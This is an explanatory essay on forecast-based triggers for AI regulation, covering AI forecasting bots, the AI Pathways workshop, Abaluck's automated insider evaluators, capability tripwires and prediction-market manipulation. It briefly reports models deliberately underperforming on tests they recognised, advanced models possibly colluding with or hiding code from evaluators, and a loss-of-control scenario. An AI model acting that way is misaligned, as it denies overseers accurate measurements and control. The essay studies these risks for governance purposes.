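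Researchers can test forecasters without waiting for disasters by asking them to predict precursors, such as a model's hacking score or its ability to help a novice make a weapon. Many of these questions resolve within a year. Questions about OpenAI's risk levels are a good example. The Forecasting Research Institute took a similar approach in September 2025, when it published an assessment of the near-term accuracy of participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who had estimated the chance of human extinction.

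Such tests can identify people who misjudge the pace of AI, but they don't check estimates of how likely a dangerous model is to lead to a catastrophic attack. Suppose forecasters give a 30% chance that a model will reach a dangerous level, and a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack if it does. The overall risk is then 0.3%. Results on many similar questions may show that the 30% is well calibrated, but if the 1% should have been 3%, the overall risk is still three times the forecast, at 0.9%.

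The AI Digest forecasters predicted 2025 FrontierMath scores almost exactly, but the scores didn't indicate how soon AI would solve a Millennium problem. Todd gave that a 7% chance by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Metaculus similarly warns in its own analysis that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

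Precursors are still worth forecasting because officials can act on them directly. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, officials have enough reason to require safeguards without knowing whether the chance of an attack is 1% or 3%.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can now produce such forecasts in minutes, and their progress seems to have surprised the Metaculus crowd too. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes was leading by 20 August. In November, Alexander cited the Cup as an example of AI forecasters equalling or beating the best humans.

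A single contest involves a lot of luck. Metaculus runs a more careful comparison called FutureEval, in which ten Pro Forecasters, selected for past accuracy, answer the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

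The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July, but it had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disagrees in *Not So Fast*. It reports that AI has not equalled its forecasters in client work, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

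Most of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months, such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries, which Metaculus gives as a typical example from the spring tournament. There is much less evidence about distant or very unusual events, and Alexander notes that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress just as the best humans have. A government that replaced its human panel with bots would get answers faster, but might not get earlier warning of AI progress.

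Consulting several bots may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The errors (forecast minus outcome) of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their forecasts is equivalent to averaging those of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. For these three models, that is about 1.2. Spiro puts the usual correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2 three people would be equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

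The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models share biases. Two forecasters who both say 50% before a coin toss will make identical errors because the toss is unpredictable, even though neither reasoned badly. The models were also older and worked without a news search. On the same questions, the best of them had a Brier score of 0.161, while the Metaculus community prediction scored 0.084.

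In FutureEval this summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did. The extra bots were weaker, so shared errors may not be the main reason, but combining many machine forecasts does not guarantee a good one.

Human forecasters can consult the same AI models, which could make their forecasts less independent of one another, even in a large crowd. Spiro tested for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched. The community predictions moved towards the models' answers, but no more than he would expect from people learning the truth for themselves. With so few questions, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one he estimated.

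## From forecast to policy: the AI Pathways workshop and proposals for triggers

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to turn forecasts into advice for US policymakers, at a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 people took part, a mix of Pro Forecasters and specialists in AI and AI policy. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, reported the results. The organizers began with four scenarios for 2030:

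- In "The Pause Perdures", society decides to stop at AI of roughly GPT-5's level and enforces the limit.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international non-profit controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement prevents rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems, people hand them more and more decisions, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply without most people knowing.
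- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI in 2028 and loses control of it, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The specialists listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the organizers looked for US policies or agreements between companies that might make a difference, and wrote forecasting questions about them. On average, only five or six people answered each question. The published figures are medians of these few answers, so a single participant could noticeably change a figure, and Aldred warned against treating them as authoritative.

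### What restrictions on self-improvement might achieve

Programmers had just released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which wrap a language model in software that lets it set its own tasks. The software calls the model repeatedly through its API, the interface that other programs use. The participants worried about recursive self-improvement, in which such a system improves its own wrapper, then uses the improved version to improve it again. They put the chance of this at 90% without restrictions on models calling their own APIs and 67% with such restrictions. They gave the restrictions a 7% chance of passing by 2027.

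The overall risk was therefore 0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90%, or about 88%. If a campaign raised the chance of restrictions from 7% to 50%, the risk would fall to about 79%, assuming the restrictions cause the difference between 67% and 90%.

Another forecast from the workshop casts doubt on that. Participants gave a 5% chance that the government would pass both API restrictions and export controls, which would stop Americans from openly releasing the most powerful language models. If both passed, they thought self-improvement was 60% likely. Export controls therefore also pass in 5 of the 7 percentage points of probability they gave to API restrictions. For the risk to average 67% over all 7 points, it must be about 85% in the 2 where API restrictions pass alone, not much below the original 90%. Rounded medians from half a dozen people can't support a firm conclusion, but taken literally they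 imply that API restrictions do little on their own. Either the export controls account for most of the reduction in risk, or a government that passed both laws would also be taking other precautions.

### Why a conditional forecast need not show cause

In FAS's *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*, Dempsey, then Metaculus' chief executive, said that conditional forecasts "give you the delta" between taking an action and not taking it. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) was more careful, noting that a single factor may drive both the condition and the outcome.

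In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight uses vitamin D to illustrate the problem. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin does little.

The workshop's own forecasts suggest how a frightening incident could distort the comparison between passing a law and not passing it. Participants gave a 10% chance that the US would limit the computation used in training by 2025, rising to 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. Suppose that such a catastrophe is as likely as not and that a law always lowers the later risk by 10 points:

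| | Chance that the law passes | Later risk without the law | Later risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a catastrophe | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| No catastrophe | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Accurate forecasters would give a 60% risk if the law passes and 57.5% if it doesn't. The law would look slightly harmful even though it lowers the risk in both cases.

Letting forecasts make the decision doesn't solve this. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system called futarchy, in which a government adopts whichever policy conditional prediction markets favour. Dynomight imagines a market that will choose one of two coins to toss and pay out on heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A is the better coin to toss, but a trader should pay more for B, because if other traders discover that B always lands tails, it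 won't be tossed and the trader will get a refund.

Hanson replied in *Decision Selection Bias* that the problem is rare overall. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he recommends allowing people with inside knowledge of the decision to trade, and announcing the decision's timing just beforehand. For an AI law, though, those insiders would include officials who could profit from steering the forecast.

### How the workshop's forecasts turned out

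Some of the deadlines have passed or are close. The table leaves out forecasts about whether particular leaders would oppose "AI racing", which are hard to judge.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| US requires reports of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Required from October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | 0.72 or 0.02 |
| Open-source equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes, about two years early | 0.30 |
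| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably, in Seoul in May 2024 | 0.25 |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| US limits computing capacity by 2027 | 15% | Not so far | 0.02 |
| US restricts models' use of APIs by 2027 | 7% | Not so far | 0.005 |

The first forecast has two scores because President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs, and President Trump revoked the order before the deadline. The six forecasts average 0.24 if that brief requirement counts, which is barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and a respectable 0.13 if it doesn't.

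Nobody can score the forecasts of 90% and 67%, because Aldred gives neither a deadline nor a test for self-improvement.

No policymaker is publicly known to have used the results. Biden's order came five months after the workshop's report, but nothing connects the two. This fits Aguirre's later conclusion that Metaculus had been of surprisingly little use to his institute. Unlike a forecast trigger, the workshop's results also did not oblige anyone to respond.

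### Abaluck's proposal

The most detailed proposal for such a trigger comes from the economist Jason Abaluck. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would give the forecasting to AI systems that can see inside the companies:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on different AI models. It doesn't tell the companies which models it has used.
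2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They run on secure machines with no outgoing connection, and they release only probabilities and sealed explanations for regulators.
3. Each evaluator separately forecasts specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the company carries on as planned.
4. A rule fixed in advance combines the risks into one headline figure.
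5. If the figure crosses a threshold, development pauses while people carry out an audit. Work resumes once the forecast risk of resuming has fallen and stayed down for a set period.

Each forecast needs precise terms. In one of Abaluck's examples, evaluators assume that OpenAI releases GPT-7 through its API before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. They then estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 and that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause.

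An evaluator inside OpenAI could have followed the training of the unreleased model that the company used on the Navier–Stokes problem, but a public crowd could not have known about the model. Outsiders can't examine an evaluator's sealed explanation, though, whereas anyone can dispute a Metaculus forecast in the comments. Abaluck wants the evaluators to prove themselves first on frequent events, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but success on these is weak evidence about rare disasters. When he wrote, AI forecasters still trailed the best human forecasters, and they have since nearly caught up on short-term questions.

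Assuming that a company carries on as planned can also bias the forecast. A company that finds something alarming may stop on its own, so the cases where it continues are mostly those where it found nothing alarming. The forecast could then understate the danger of continuing regardless of what the company finds. Abaluck acknowledges that regulators would ideally know how each intervention changes the risk. He argues that his forecasts can show that action is needed, though not which action.

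He doesn't set a threshold, but says that an extinction risk above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. He also suggests that the headline figure could be the largest of the separate risks. That figure could be low even when the total risk is serious. For example, five independent disasters with a 4% chance each give an 18% chance of at least one.

### Triggers based on what AI can already do

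Most existing commitments depend on tests. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay the model if necessary. One of his candidate tripwires is the ability to guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a catastrophic biological or chemical weapon. He looks for capabilities with a non-trivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

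Karnofsky would pair each capability with a "limit eval", the hardest test that developers could realistically run. To test for weapons capability, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task of equal difficulty. If the amateur succeeded, a company would find that result harder to dispute than a forecast.

Abaluck objects that measured capabilities may be a poor guide to danger, or may appear only after a model has become dangerous in a way nobody measured. A model may also deliberately underperform. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites experiments in which models did so when they recognized they were being tested.

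A government could use forecasts of the test result itself. It might start training inspectors when forecasters see a 30% chance that some model will pass the weapons test within a year, and require safeguards once a model passes. This would give it time to make cheap preparations before it has the firmer evidence needed to justify expensive rules.

### False alarms

Suppose a regulator pauses development whenever a perfectly calibrated forecast of disaster reaches exactly 20%, and the pauses don't affect the risk. Four times out of five, no disaster follows. The chance that no disaster follows any of the first three alarms is 0.8³, or 51%, so the system is more likely than not to look useless after three expensive pauses.

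The threshold may need to be even lower. A $20 billion pause that would prevent a $500 billion disaster is worthwhile at any risk above 4%, and alarms at that threshold would be false 24 times out of 25. The policy would still be sound, but a government would have difficulty defending it after ten false alarms.

### Who would want to move the forecast

A company facing a pause would want the forecast low. Campaigners who favour a pause would want it high, and so might a rival that was behind or already had its licence. Investors could bet on AI shares and then try to set off the trigger. Even a trader with no interest in the policy may have a reason to interfere. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some markets used to make decisions, a fully informed trader can profit by causing the worse option to win.

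Early laboratory experiments on manipulating prediction markets were reassuring. In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders extra if prices were high, and the other traders allowed for the bias. Oprea and Porter (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, gave some traders a stake in what onlookers believed. These traders tried to influence prices, but the onlookers' forecasts were no less accurate. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, showed in a mathematical model that manipulation can make prices more accurate, since informed traders earn more by correcting them.

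Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, made the manipulators much stronger. Ordinary traders received hints about whether an asset was worth 100 or nothing, and the hints were correct two-thirds of the time. The manipulators knew the asset's value, had plenty of money and earned more when the onlookers' forecasts were worse. They misled the onlookers. The experiment deliberately favoured the manipulators and had only one session for each version of the market, but a company trying to avoid a costly pause might have similar motives and resources.

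The best field evidence on manipulation comes from Manifold, a prediction market site. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 markets to be pushed up 5 percentage points, pushed down 5 points or left alone. The gap between the raised and lowered groups began at about 10 points and was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. The researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

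Markets with many traders recovered faster. In the first week, those with more traders than the median reversed 33% of the change, compared with 17% for the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47%, compared with 23% for the rest, though this difference could be due to chance.

Manifold is a better comparison for Metaculus than a conventional market is. During the main experiment, its users traded play money, which they could donate to charity but not withdraw, and many cared about their place on the leaderboard. But one small trade can move a Manifold price by 5 points, while a single extreme forecast has little effect on a Metaculus median. A distorted median is also harder to correct than a distorted price, because nobody can bet heavily against it.

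Anyone trying to manipulate Metaculus would therefore need many accounts rather than a lot of money. If 11 forecasts were spaced evenly from 5% to 55%, the median would be 30%, and four new accounts forecasting 99% would raise it to 40%. With 1,100 forecasts spread over the same range, the same shift would take about 400 accounts. Some of the Metaculus questions most relevant to policy have had as few as 11 forecasters.

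When a question's resolution is disputed, a company could influence forecasts without posting any. Forecasters have to predict how administrators will interpret the wording, so the company could lobby for a narrow reading. It could also withhold a result that would settle the question. The AGI questions already lag behind what AI can do, and a company that wanted to delay regulation would have a reason to keep them open.

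### When a warning changes the outcome

Even an honest forecast becomes harder to interpret when people act on it. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott studied regulators who use the market prices of banks' securities to decide when to intervene. Knowledge at Wharton calls the problem a "hall-of-mirrors" effect. A very low price gives regulators a reason to rescue a bank, but if investors expect a rescue, the price may stay too high to prompt one.

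A forecast trigger can have the same problem. Suppose that the risk of an AI disaster is 40% without licensing and 5% with it, and that licensing begins when the forecast reaches 20%. No forecast can then be right, because any forecast of 20% or more lowers the true risk to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 40%.

Metaculus could instead ask for the risk if licensing doesn't begin. The correct answer would then be 40% whatever the government does. But if that forecast triggers licensing, the condition is false and Metaculus annuls the question. People who want licensing could therefore forecast 90% without harming their scores, as long as the trigger works. Metaculus would still score forecasts that stayed below the threshold, but its public track record would include none of the warnings that led to licensing.

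With licensing in place, no disaster would follow in 19 cases out of 20, so critics could also call the original 40% forecast a false alarm even though licensing had reduced the risk.

### Defences and their costs

Random decisions would make some of the warnings testable. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always picking the best-looking option can fail to reward honest forecasts, and that giving every option some chance of being chosen can fix this. Hanson proposes rolling two dice and, if both show one, letting a coin toss decide the policy. Forecasters would estimate what happens in that case, where the decision reveals nothing about the state of the world. But two ones come up on average only once in 36 rolls, and no government could easily justify ignoring a warning of mass deaths because of a coin toss. Governments could more reasonably randomize smaller decisions,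 such as which companies get an extra inspection.

A government could guard against manipulation by using the average forecast over a month. This would stop a brief attack, but on Manifold about 70% of the original gap remained after 30 days, and a month's delay uses up lead time. The government could instead require several platforms to agree, although their forecasters read the same news and each other's forecasts. Relying on a small group of vetted professionals would make fake accounts useless, but companies would know exactly whom to lobby.

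More openness might help. Deck and colleagues found that outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative even when completed trades were misleading. The closest equivalent on Metaculus is the full spread of forecasts, where a cluster of new accounts at 99% would stand out. But frequent talk of manipulation also does harm. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which suspicion alone made managers trust the market less and choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating it.

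The public could not manipulate Abaluck's evaluators, but companies could hide information from them. He proposes audits and heavy penalties for concealment, including criminal liability. He also worries that advanced models might collude with the evaluators or hide code from them, and doubts that anyone can entirely prevent such hiding.

Mehta suggests a less automatic approach called "guided discretion", borrowed from banking regulation. His main trigger is a public index of how fast AI capabilities are rising, not a forecast, but the principle would work for either. When the index rises, the regulator must respond publicly but decides how far to tighten the rules. A manipulated forecast would then lead to a public review rather than a pause, and a false alarm would do much less harm. However, the regulator could dismiss a real warning, particularly if the companies it oversees are lobbying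 it to wait.
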